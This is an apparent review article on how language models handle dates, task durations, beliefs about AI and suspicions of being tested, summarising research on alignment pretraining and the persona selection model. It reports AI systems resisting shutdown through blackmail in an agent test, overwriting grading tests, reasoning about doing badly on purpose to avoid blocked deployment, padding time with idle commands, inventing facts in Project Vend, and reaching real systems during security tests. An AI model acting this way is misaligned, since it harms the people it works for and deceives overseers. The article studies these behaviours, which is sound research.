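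The researchers then made timely switching rare in the training games. When the player used the hammer in at most 1 in 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned to switch, and the models became even less likely to try the hammer. The odds that the lock had changed were the same as before. The models rarely tried the hammer because the training games rarely showed the player using it in time, so reinforcement learning had few successes to reward. An observer could mistake this for too much confidence in the key. With four to eight times as much reinforcement learning at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch.

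## What date it is and how long work takes

A language model has no clock, and its weights stay the same after training ends, so it can learn today's date only from its input. If the input doesn't indicate the date, the model's best evidence is its training text, which contains little or nothing written after a certain date, called the *training cutoff*.

People always use a model after its training cutoff. Suppose the training text ends in December 2024, the developer releases the model in July 2025, and people use it evenly over the following year. The average date of use is then January 2026, 13 months after the cutoff, and a model that assumes it is still 2024 is wrong every time. If the input doesn't include a date, the model would do better to guess a year or so later than its newest training text.

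### Where a model's knowledge ends

The cutoff is often less sharp than the single date a developer publishes. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates after which the answers suddenly got worse. Grok-4 answered well until late 2024, which matches the cutoff xAI gives. Claude Sonnet 4's average score, out of 2, dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 for events after February 2023 and then to 0.05 for events after December 2024. Anthropic's published cutoff of January 2025 matches only the later drop. The earlier drop may mean the model learned from much less text about 2023 and 2024, but it also declined to answer nearly half the questions about that period, so it may have known more than its score suggests.

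Asking a model for its training cutoff is unreliable. Grok-4 answered November 2023, a year too early. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021, two years before the date at which its answers got worse and nearly three years before the cutoff OpenAI gives. September 2021 was also the cutoff of the original GPT-4, so the newer model may have picked up the date from text about older models.

Outdated knowledge can affect an answer even when the question doesn't mention a date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with a certain level of lead in their blood needed any intervention. The EU had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, a few months after the model's probable cutoff. The model relied on older, less protective US thresholds and gave no warning that its information might be out of date.

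### Verb tense and the stated year

Van Adrichem and colleagues used a model's verb tenses to infer what year it takes to be the present, and also asked it for the year directly. The tense test came within about 10 months of the training cutoff on average, while an older method, which compares how well a model predicts text from different dates, was off by 2.7 years on the same 13 models. Tense works well because writers unintentionally reveal when they are writing. Anyone who writes "In 2019 there was" shows that 2019 is over. Counting such phrases in samples of OLMo 2's training text gave similar results. The counts implied 2020 for the first stage of pretraining and 2024 for the second, while the tenses of the 7-billion-parameter model implied 2022 and 2024.

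The year a model gives when asked the date comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Before SFT, the OLMo 2 models named years that averaged between 2011 and 2016, and the answers varied with the wording of the question. After SFT, they answered 2023 every time. Researchers then changed the SFT examples for a 1-billion-parameter model. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still answered consistently, but with 2021. When they added 200 to every year in the examples, it answered 2223. SFT had taught the model to give one answer, and the years in the examples determined what that answer was. But even the model that answered 2223 used verb tenses that implied the year was 2022.

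In the earlier finding, a year in the prompt usually changed the year the model stated (94.6% of cases) but hardly ever its tenses (1.7%). That model had 1 billion parameters, and its supervised fine-tuning examples had included a prompt giving the year. Without that training, the stated year matched the prompt only about half the time. Larger models varied a lot. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B both always stated the year in the prompt, but the 27B model shifted its tenses to match 53.3% of the time, the best result for tense, while the 9B model did so only 1.1% of the time. Editing the weights directly could change the year implied by the tenses, but it left the stated year almost unchanged.

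A model that fails to shift its tenses may not be wrong about the date. On Andreas's account, a model predicts what a particular writer would write next, and the writer of "In 2030 there" probably wrote it before the model's cutoff, whatever year the prompt gives. The researchers used an instruction version of the tense test, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

### Dates in the prompt

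Many chat systems insert the current date into the system prompt, a hidden section at the start of the prompt. This can change a model's answers to questions unrelated to the date. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) ran six open models on four standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and coding, changing only the date. When the date changed from one to another within 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of items switched between right and wrong. Overall scores moved by only about 2 percentage points because most of the switches cancelled out.

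Most of this probably happens because any small change to a model's input or computation can tip a close decision, and has little to do with what the models expect of the year. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3% of items, about as many as changing how many questions the computer processed at once (4.2%).

Zahran and colleagues searched for the dates that most changed the models' output. Some dates, in years such as 1963 and 3846, lowered accuracy by about 20 points in the smaller of two Llama models and up to 36.5 points in the larger, mostly because the models refused to answer. Llama's system prompt includes the training cutoff alongside the date. The other four models showed no statistically significant loss. Dates in 1970 and 2000, which a computer with a faulty clock might send, did no more harm than random recent ones, so a date before the cutoff does not reliably cause refusals.

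### Gemini and the year 2025

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it the year was 2025. The model's training data ended in 2024, and it had no internet connection at first. It rejected the date and accused Karpathy of trickery, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. Once it could look things up, it accepted the date and apologized. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes the model as reporting "a massive case of temporal shock".

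Earlier that year, people had described something similar in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum. One user found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in Google's consumer app, where it could use tools, but gave the date as May 2024 in the developer version.

Search results did not always convince a model of the date. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, gives examples of Gemini 3 reasoning about current events with search results in front of it. When the author asked who led the US Department of War, the model answered correctly, but in its reasoning it had called the news reports "alternate reality or satire". In another case it took the date in its prompt as a further sign that it was being tested. A news report from 2026 is strong evidence of the year, but a model that suspects the report was invented will learn very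 little from ten more. The author found that the final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the main problem was wasted reasoning.

### Why a training cutoff is not the whole explanation

Some language models accuse users of trickery when shown a date after their training cutoff. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an informal study of where this behaviour comes from. The team wrote 800 prompts that asked a model to summarize documents dated 2026. An automated grader counted how often the model expressed doubt, in its reasoning or its answer, that the year was 2026.

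The standard version of Gemini 3 Flash often expressed such doubt, while Olmo 3, an open model from another developer, did not. To find the cause, the team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, changing only the responses it learned to imitate. The doubt persisted when a newer Gemini model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the responses, but largely disappeared with Olmo 3's original responses, which came from two other companies' models. When the team used responses from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, the trained model's doubt again rose and fell with that of the model it imitated.

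All of these runs used the same base model, so its cutoff cannot explain the difference between them. The cutoff may still be necessary for a model to doubt the date, since a model whose training text covered 2026 would have less reason to. But whether a model summarized a surprising document or disputed its date depended mostly on the responses it was trained on, which were written by an earlier model that also had an outdated expectation of the date.

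The team then looked for the responses that caused the doubt. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo 3's response mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for those prompts and Olmo 3's for the rest was enough to produce the doubt, while using Olmo 3's for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed it. However, when the team deleted the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's responses to all the others, the doubt hardly decreased. Something in the remaining responses was enough to pass it on, perhaps milder signs of the same attitude, but the team does not know what. Including examples of a model treating the date normally worked much better than only removing the bad examples.

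The grader counted only doubt that the model expressed. A Gemini model trained on Olmo 3's responses might still expect the year to be 2024 and not mention it, much as the OLMo 2 model that answered 2223 kept its old verb tenses. Doubt about the date may also be less specific to Google's models than the anecdotes suggest. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post ran a quick test and found that two of Google's open Gemma models expressed not much more disbelief about dates than Qwen3.5-27B did.

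### Predicting how long a task will take

A model also learns little about its own speed from text. People often write about how long things take them, but a new model's training text cannot record how fast it runs, because nobody has run it yet. Its speed also depends on the computer it runs on, and nothing in the prompt indicates which computer that is. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on one computer and 20 on another.

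Garikaparthi gave four models 68 short tasks, such as writing code or summarizing text, and asked each model beforehand how many seconds it would need. The two OpenAI models guessed too high, with median estimates of 6.1 times the actual duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. The paper's summary reports estimates 4 to 7 times too long, which describes only these two models. The two small open models mostly guessed too low, with medians of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual duration, and their estimates had no significant relation to how long the tasks took. GPT-5's estimates rose with the actual durations (a correlation of 0.55).

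GPT-5 seems to have judged how long a task would take by how hard it sounded. In 11 pairs where the task labelled harder finished sooner, it correctly picked the slower task only twice. The sample was very small, and the tasks in a pair often took similar times, such as 9.4 and 10.1 seconds. When tasks were paired at random, the differences were larger and models were nearly always right.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the largest study of newer systems. It collected 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from science questions to computer use and AI research. It tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Each agent forecast how many minutes a task would take, and a separate run with no time limit measured how long the agent took. In other runs, the researchers asked the agents to work for a specific length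 of time.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median actual time | 13 min | 6 min | 10 min |
| Typical forecast error | 2.6× | 3.8× | 2.9× |
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9× | 5.0× | 12.1× |

Most forecasts were too long, but they rose roughly in proportion to the actual times. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were about three times the actual times on tasks of all lengths, so anyone using it as a planner could correct much of the error by dividing its forecasts by three. The other two models' forecasts were only 1.3 to 1.4 times the actual times on average, and most of their error was scatter, with some forecasts too long and others too short.

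Slightly older models forecast about the same time for every task. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild programs from scratch, and both usually predicted about an hour and a half. Opus 4.8 looked well calibrated because its runs happened to average 85 minutes. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, so similar forecasts made it look four times too pessimistic. When Opus 4.8 finished a program in less than 25 minutes, its forecast was as far off as GPT-5.5's.

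### Whether the estimates are human work times

Models may give these long forecasts because they repeat how long the work would take a person. If so, their forecasts should be the same no matter who the question says is doing the work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this by asking Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in 4,100 separate sessions, how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional".

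Fable 5's estimates for a human were about four times as long as its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Changing "complete" to "finish" in the question had a much smaller effect, shifting the estimates by about 10% at most. The gap between the human and self estimates was much larger for some big projects. Fable 5 estimated that rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the programming language Lua, would take it 8 hours and a human 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Both models also expected to be slightly faster than other AI agents.

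These models were therefore not just repeating human work times. Garikaparthi's results also suggest this, although the paper calls the estimates human-scale. At six times the actual duration, GPT-5's forecast for a 90-second task would have been nine minutes. The hardest tasks included writing a regular-expression engine, a program that searches text for patterns, and few programmers could write one in nine minutes.

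The models may still start from human times when they estimate their own. On short tasks, Fable 5 and Sol gave about the same estimate for themselves as for a person, while on long tasks they expected to be around ten times faster. Their forecasts for themselves were also least accurate on short tasks. Both results would follow if the models began with a human time and reduced it only for large projects, where they may have learned that AI is much faster. But the experiment varied only the question, so it could not show how the models made their estimates. When asked to explain an estimate for themselves, they listed the steps the work required and never mentioned being an AI.

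### Looking back, with and without a clock

In Garikaparthi's tests, models were no better at saying how long a task had taken than at predicting how long it would take. On short tasks, where the models had no timestamps or other information about elapsed time, GPT-4o reported 42 seconds for work that had taken it 8 seconds. On longer tasks with tools, it reported 30 seconds for work that had taken 10 minutes.

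The agents in AgentTime usually did have such information. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked them how long their finished runs of 23 tasks had taken. With a tool that reported the elapsed time, the agents' estimates were almost exact. Without it, the estimates were still good, and Sol's were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. The records of the agents' work contained clues such as file dates and the running times in test reports, and many agents searched for them.

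The researchers then removed these clues, along with the hidden reasoning stored in the records. Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and the other two agents' errors rose to about 2.6. Astra often declined to give a number until asked again, which seems right given how little evidence it had. Most of the error for the two OpenAI agents came from short science questions. On the other tasks, all three agents were off by a factor of 2 or less, perhaps because a record with more steps usually means a longer run. So the agents inferred elapsed time from evidence.

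A model may not use the evidence it has about time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a test called TicToc, in which agents had to decide whether their information was old enough to need looking up again. The agents still made mistakes when timestamps were added.

### Working for a requested time

For the duration requests, the researchers ended each task with an instruction to work for "a full" length of time, from one minute to 60 hours. Every agent could check a clock. Astra usually finished close to the requested time. Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed, so it ran over on 79% of the shortest requests for each task and stopped early on 89% of the longest. But on open-ended work, such as optimizing a program, it did work considerably longer when asked.

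Fable 5.1 followed the requests worst, even though its forecasts had the smallest typical error of the three, so a poor sense of how long tasks take does not explain the failure. Part of the problem was that it checked the clock too late. Asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it reasoned for ten minutes, then checked the time to pace itself and answered at 15 minutes. That run was in Codex, as part of a test in which the software was swapped to see whether Claude Code was responsible. The gap between Fable and Astra stayed almost the same. The researchers suspect that Astra succeeded because of reinforcement learning on instructions about time, but they did not test this.

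An agent can also finish on time without working the whole time. Of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, 74 ended with the agent rechecking earlier work, and in 14 the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command that only waited. Extra time often made little difference. For nearly two thirds of the tasks, the score was the same at the longest requested time as at the shortest, though the longest was typically 16 times as long. But some early stops lowered the score considerably. On one computer-use task, Fable 5.1 scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

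## What models learn to expect of AI, including themselves

A new model's training text cannot describe that model, but it contains a lot about AI, including novels about rebellious computers, news about chatbots, and research papers on how an AI might deceive the people testing it. Post-training then teaches the model to answer as an AI assistant. If the model has learned from this writing how AIs behave, it may behave that way itself.

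Researchers call an AI *misaligned* when it acts against what its developers or users intend, for example by deceiving them or resisting being shut down. *Self-fulfilling misalignment* is the hypothesis that training models on text about misaligned AI helps make them misaligned. The idea is plausible because the experiments on out-of-context reasoning showed that a model can act on something it has only read about. But a model could also learn to associate rebellious computers only with fiction, or post-training could replace whatever it had learned.

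### Changing what the pretraining text describes

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models that differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on web text after a filter had removed most text about AI, which was about 9% of the data. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction, and each showed an AI facing a high-stakes choice. The AI always took the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

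The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The synthetic documents were based on 2,671 of these scenarios. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would extend to situations the documents did not cover. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

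| Training text | Scenarios used for the documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45% to 31% is the best evidence here that ordinary writing about AI makes a model expect worse behaviour from AI. But choosing at random would give 50%, so even the model trained on ordinary text slightly favoured the aligned action on average. Adding documents about misaligned AI had a small effect on the scenarios they were based on and none on the others. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence that good examples help than that bad ones harm.

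Adding examples of AI behaving well also worked better than removing text about AI. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the aligned documents, the AI considers the harmful action and rejects it. The filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about such choices.

All four models then went through the same post-training, which was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by training to prefer better responses over worse ones. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about aligned AI. The model trained on text about misaligned AI ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text, which the hypothesis does not predict. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in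 post-training.

The timing of the aligned documents made little difference to the final result. A model given half a billion tokens of them at the very end of base-model training made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for a model given about ten times as much text spread throughout. Adding the documents also lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability from 49% to between 45% and 47%.

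These models were too weak to use tools or carry out long tasks, so the study measured only which of two written actions they chose. A model could learn that AIs in stories usually pick the responsible-sounding option, yet not behave that way itself when doing real work. The researchers also trained only one model per condition, and their post-training did not include the reinforcement learning (RL) on reasoning that developers now use. Their safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests from users rather than the deception and power-seeking covered by the test.

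### Documents about cheating

A year earlier, in January 2025, Hu and colleagues had tested something similar at Anthropic. They studied *reward hacking*, which is getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They trained models on one of two sets of synthetic documents, describing a Claude that either often reward hacks or never does. Both sets used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so any difference between the resulting models probably came from what the documents claimed about Claude.

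The largest model cheated on 4.7% of tasks before this training, 9.1% after training on text stating that Claude cheats, and 3.5% after training on text stating that it does not. Claude Haiku, a separate model, showed the same pattern, but some of the smaller models did not. Many of the cases of cheating were mild, such as an exaggerated product review. Attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code rose from 0.02% to 0.09% of coding tasks.

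Realistic post-training removed the increase in test overwriting and nearly all of the increase in deception, but some smaller changes in milder behaviour remained. Another experiment suggests that the documents can have an effect that ordinary tests miss. After SFT for helpfulness, all the models showed very little reward-seeking. But when they were then trained with RL in a setting that rewarded cheating, the models previously trained on documents about a cheating Claude became more reward-seeking than the others.

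### Attempts to repeat the result in stronger models

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a much more capable model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 aligned documents, another on 230,000 misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

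On the original two-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On seven tests of chat behaviour, models trained on the aligned and misaligned documents mostly scored similarly, and both did as well as or better than the model trained on neither. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, the three averages did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that text about alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the model, whether the AI in the text behaved well or badly.

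Anthropic had better results with different documents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent reads a company's emails, learns that an employee is about to shut it down, and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed him. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through RL aimed at preventing harm.

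The two companies' results conflict less than they seem. OpenAI's models behaved clearly differently after training on aligned rather than misaligned documents on only two chat tests, but one of these was blackmail, where the models trained on aligned documents behaved better. The companies' training methods also differed. Anthropic's documents referred to Claude by name and explained the reasons for its choices, and its RL rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. Any of these differences could account for Anthropic's larger effect.

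Kutasov and colleagues think Claude blackmailed people because its safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. In their view, Claude treated the unfamiliar situation as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in such stories. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

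Anthropic publicly attributed the blackmail primarily to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The experiments support a weaker claim, that good stories reduce blackmail. Good stories could do so even if stories about evil AI had not caused it. To test the stronger claim, Anthropic would have to remove the stories about evil AI from pretraining and see whether the blackmail stopped.

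### Post-training as choosing a character

Marks and colleagues call their account the *persona selection model*, and it explains why descriptions of AI might matter at all. The characters a model learns in pretraining include AIs, and post-training provides evidence about which character the Assistant is. In the notation of Bayes' rule,

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

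The first term on the right comes from pretraining. The second is the probability that the character would give the responses in the post-training examples. Each example therefore makes some characters more probable, along with all their other traits.

Models trained only to write insecure code sometimes go on to express a wish to harm people. One possible explanation is that the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable, since someone who slips security flaws into a program without being asked may well be malicious. Similarly, a model trained to use outdated names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, giving the number of US states as 38.

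When researchers made Claude Opus 4 continue a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, it gave the goal as "making paperclips". This is a stock example from writing about dangerous AI, and Marks and colleagues consider it very unlikely that post-training had encouraged this answer. The answer shows that the model drew on such writing for a plausible goal. It isn't evidence that the model had a secret goal, because the researchers had already written that there was one.

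A commenter on the essay by Marks and colleagues objected that the account could have explained the opposite results equally well. If the models had stayed friendly, the explanation could have been that most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious. The account's prediction depends on how much more likely malicious authors are than careless ones to write the code in each example. Suppose 1 in 100 possible authors is malicious, and malicious authors are twice as likely to write it. Each example then doubles the odds of malice, so the probability is only 2% after one example but 91% after ten. If careless authors are just as likely to write such code, the probability stays at 1% however many examples there are. Nobody has measured that ratio, so the account does not make a firm prediction about insecure code.

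One of the essay's authors replied that the flaws in the training examples looked deliberate, and that the bird names would be hard to explain any other way. The commenter disagreed about the code. They conceded that the bird names were a harder case, but still wanted to see surprising predictions made in advance.

*Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) provides a stronger test, because it changed what cheating implied about the model without stopping the cheating. Models that learned to cheat during RL became misaligned in other ways too. When one line in the system prompt presented cheating as acceptable, they still cheated more than 99% of the time, but their misalignment at the end of training was 75–90% lower. That line should have made little difference if only the rewarded actions mattered. The character account can explain the drop, because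 cheating with permission is not evidence of bad character.

Marks and colleagues accept that post-training can also teach new abilities, and that it might create goals that don't belong to any character in the text. They expect this to become more likely as developers use more RL.

### The case for post-training examples

The main rival view is that post-training examples shape a model's behavior much more than pretraining does. The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, despite all the text about the Terminator in its pretraining data. This argument is good for ordinary conversations, for which developers have plenty of examples, but weaker for situations the examples do not cover, such as the blackmail test.

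In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a comparison between the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which had been through SFT and RL, and versions the team made by giving the base models only SFT. The two versions of each model scored much the same on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and cheating at programming tasks, and behaved similarly on 50,000 prompts from real users. Most of the safety-related traits the team measured therefore seem to come from pretraining and SFT together. The team had not expected this result and warns that it may not hold for other developers' models or future versions of Gemini. The comparison also can't show whether pretraining or SFT mattered more, because both versions had been through both stages.

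The team's experiment on doubt about the date, described in the previous section, separates them better because it changed only the SFT responses, keeping the base model and prompts the same. Google DeepMind used the same method to study blackmail. Gemini 3 Flash still blackmailed people after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but largely stopped after training on the responses in Olmo 3's training data. It still identified the opportunity for blackmail almost as often, so loss of ability was not the main reason for the change.

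Much of the effect came from 540 of the 10,000 prompts, in which one of the models role-played. Using Gemini's responses for those prompts and Olmo 3's for the rest was enough to produce blackmail, and swapping the two sources prevented it. Deleting the 540 prompts had almost no effect. The team thinks that Gemini blackmails people because it readily plays along with a scenario, and that it learns this habit from the responses of an earlier Gemini.

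This is strong evidence that SFT responses can determine whether a given base model blackmails people, and therefore against the view that pretraining alone determines it. It is weaker evidence against the character account, because that account says those responses select the character. It also doesn't explain where the earlier Gemini's tendency to blackmail came from. The character account does not easily explain a third trait, the distress Gemini expresses when users repeatedly tell it that it is wrong. This trait depended on which prompts the model trained on and hardly at all on who wrote the responses. It is therefore unlikely that a single "Gemini character" explains all three traits.

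In the same month, Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* compared documents with chat examples. Some versions of Gemini 3 Flash were trained on documents describing Gemini as having certain good traits, some on conversations in which an assistant showed those traits, and some on both. The documents were much better at teaching the model to list the traits when asked about its values, but the chat examples more reliably improved its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, such as a long conversation with someone suffering from delusions. Early versions trained on documents could name the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Later documents improved behaviour on most tests, often adding to the benefit of the chat examples.

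Chat examples can also teach a model an expectation that nobody intended. One team trained a model on examples in which the assistant asked users to clarify vague requests. Each example was reasonable, but together they taught the model that an assistant always asks for clarification, and it began asking users to clarify "What is 1+1?".

### Claims to have a body

Most first-person writing comes from people, so a model that speaks as "I" may sometimes write what a person would write. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the model searched for products, set prices and messaged customers, while people did the physical work.

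On 31 March, the model referred to a conversation with someone at Andon Labs called Sarah, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another company to restock the shop. That night it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it could not wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It later invented a meeting in which security told it the whole thing was an April Fools' joke, and then went back to normal.

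The model's prompt described it as "a digital agent" and explained that people would do the physical tasks. But the prompt also called it the owner of a vending machine and gave it a home office, details that usually belong to a human shopkeeper. Marks and colleagues see the episode as the model simulating the Assistant as a literal human. They also cite OpenAI's o3, which sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro.

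Anthropic says it does not know what triggered the episode. The model had been working for a long time and had been told some false things, such as that it was using email when it was using Slack. Inventing a colleague may also have led the model to invent more, since a model predicts from its own earlier output. This was one uncontrolled incident with a model that is now old, so it cannot show which explanation is right or how often such episodes happen. The model seems unlikely to have had a lasting belief that it had a body, because it stopped claiming to have one after about a day.

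### Predicting their own success

Models can also misjudge their own abilities. This probably matters more often than their stranger mistakes about themselves, because an agent has to decide which tasks to attempt. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks, and separately had them try. Every model overestimated how many it would solve. Most still gave higher probabilities, on average, to the tasks they could solve than to the ones they could not. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling the two apart, although Claude models did improve.

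A model's ability to distinguish the tasks it will solve from those it will fail is separate from its ability to estimate its chances accurately. If it gives itself a 90% chance on every task it will solve and an 80% chance on every task it will fail, it distinguishes them perfectly, but it is badly overconfident and will attempt them all.

To measure what this costs, the researchers offered models a series of nine contracts, each for one programming task. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed, so with a probability p of success the expected profit was

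p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = $(2p − 1)

Accepting a contract is profitable on average only if the model has more than a 50% chance of solving the task. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts after seeing its failures, and its profit stayed around zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract and began to make money. It still overestimated its chances and was no better at picking out the tasks it could solve, so it earned more mainly by becoming more cautious.

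All the models made roughly sensible decisions given their estimates of their own ability. Someone who saw only a model's losses might conclude that it was reckless, when its estimate was wrong.

Models' estimates did not reliably improve as they worked through a task. In another experiment, ten models worked on 500 longer software problems and estimated their chance of success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models with reasoning turned on did no better than the others. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also found overconfidence on multi-step tasks, and concluded that models' tendency to favour their own work does not explain it.

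Neither study shows that the overconfidence comes from text. Models that judged themselves by what they had read about AI might underrate themselves, because that writing describes older and mostly weaker systems. Recent agents do seem to underrate their speed, usually forecasting that a task will take them longer than it does. Overconfidence about success could instead come from human writing, because people publish far more working code than failed attempts, or from post-training that rewards confident answers. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models on different accounts of what they can do and comparing their estimates, much as Tice and colleagues did with accounts of how AIs behave.

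## When a model takes a real situation for a test

Language models are trained on many invented situations before anyone uses them. Their training text includes novels, exam questions and accounts of AI safety tests, and in reinforcement learning they often practise on mock websites and computer systems where nothing they do affects anyone. Anthropic suggests that this may bias its models towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. A training cutoff can add to the problem, because a model may mistake true reports of later events for fiction, as Gemini 3 did. Gemini 3's mistake mostly wasted reasoning, but an agent that makes the same mistake while controlling a computer can harm people it believes are fictional.

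A model that suspects someone is testing its conduct may behave better than usual, but one that concludes the people and computers around it are fake may do things it would otherwise refuse.

### How well models recognize tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge which of 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests and which came from real use. When a randomly chosen test transcript was compared with a randomly chosen real one, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test transcript a higher probability of being a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The models also tended to overestimate how likely a transcript was to come from a test.

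Overestimating the chance of a test matters most when tests are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a model's tasks is a test, and the model labels 80% of tests and 5% of real tasks as tests. In 100,000 tasks, it would identify 80 of the 100 tests but mistake 4,995 real tasks for tests, so about 98% of the tasks it labelled as tests would be real.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its o3 model began to reason more about tests during part of its RL training, before any safety training. On tests of whether the model behaves as intended, the share of samples in which it mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model had not begun to see tests of its conduct everywhere.

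The model's reasoning about being evaluated also depended on its incentives. In one test, the researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. This reasoning then increased over training. When they told it that scoring below the threshold would block its deployment, the reasoning did not increase.

Models rarely write about tests or oversight in real use. OpenAI confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding agent, Codex, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in another sample. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites a later OpenAI report that a model showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic. These figures cover different models and kinds of reasoning,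 so they do not show a trend. They also leave out any suspicion that a model does not write down.

### The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained access to real organizations' computer systems during security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organization's computers and find hidden information. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no access to the internet, but a misconfiguration let them reach it. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs.

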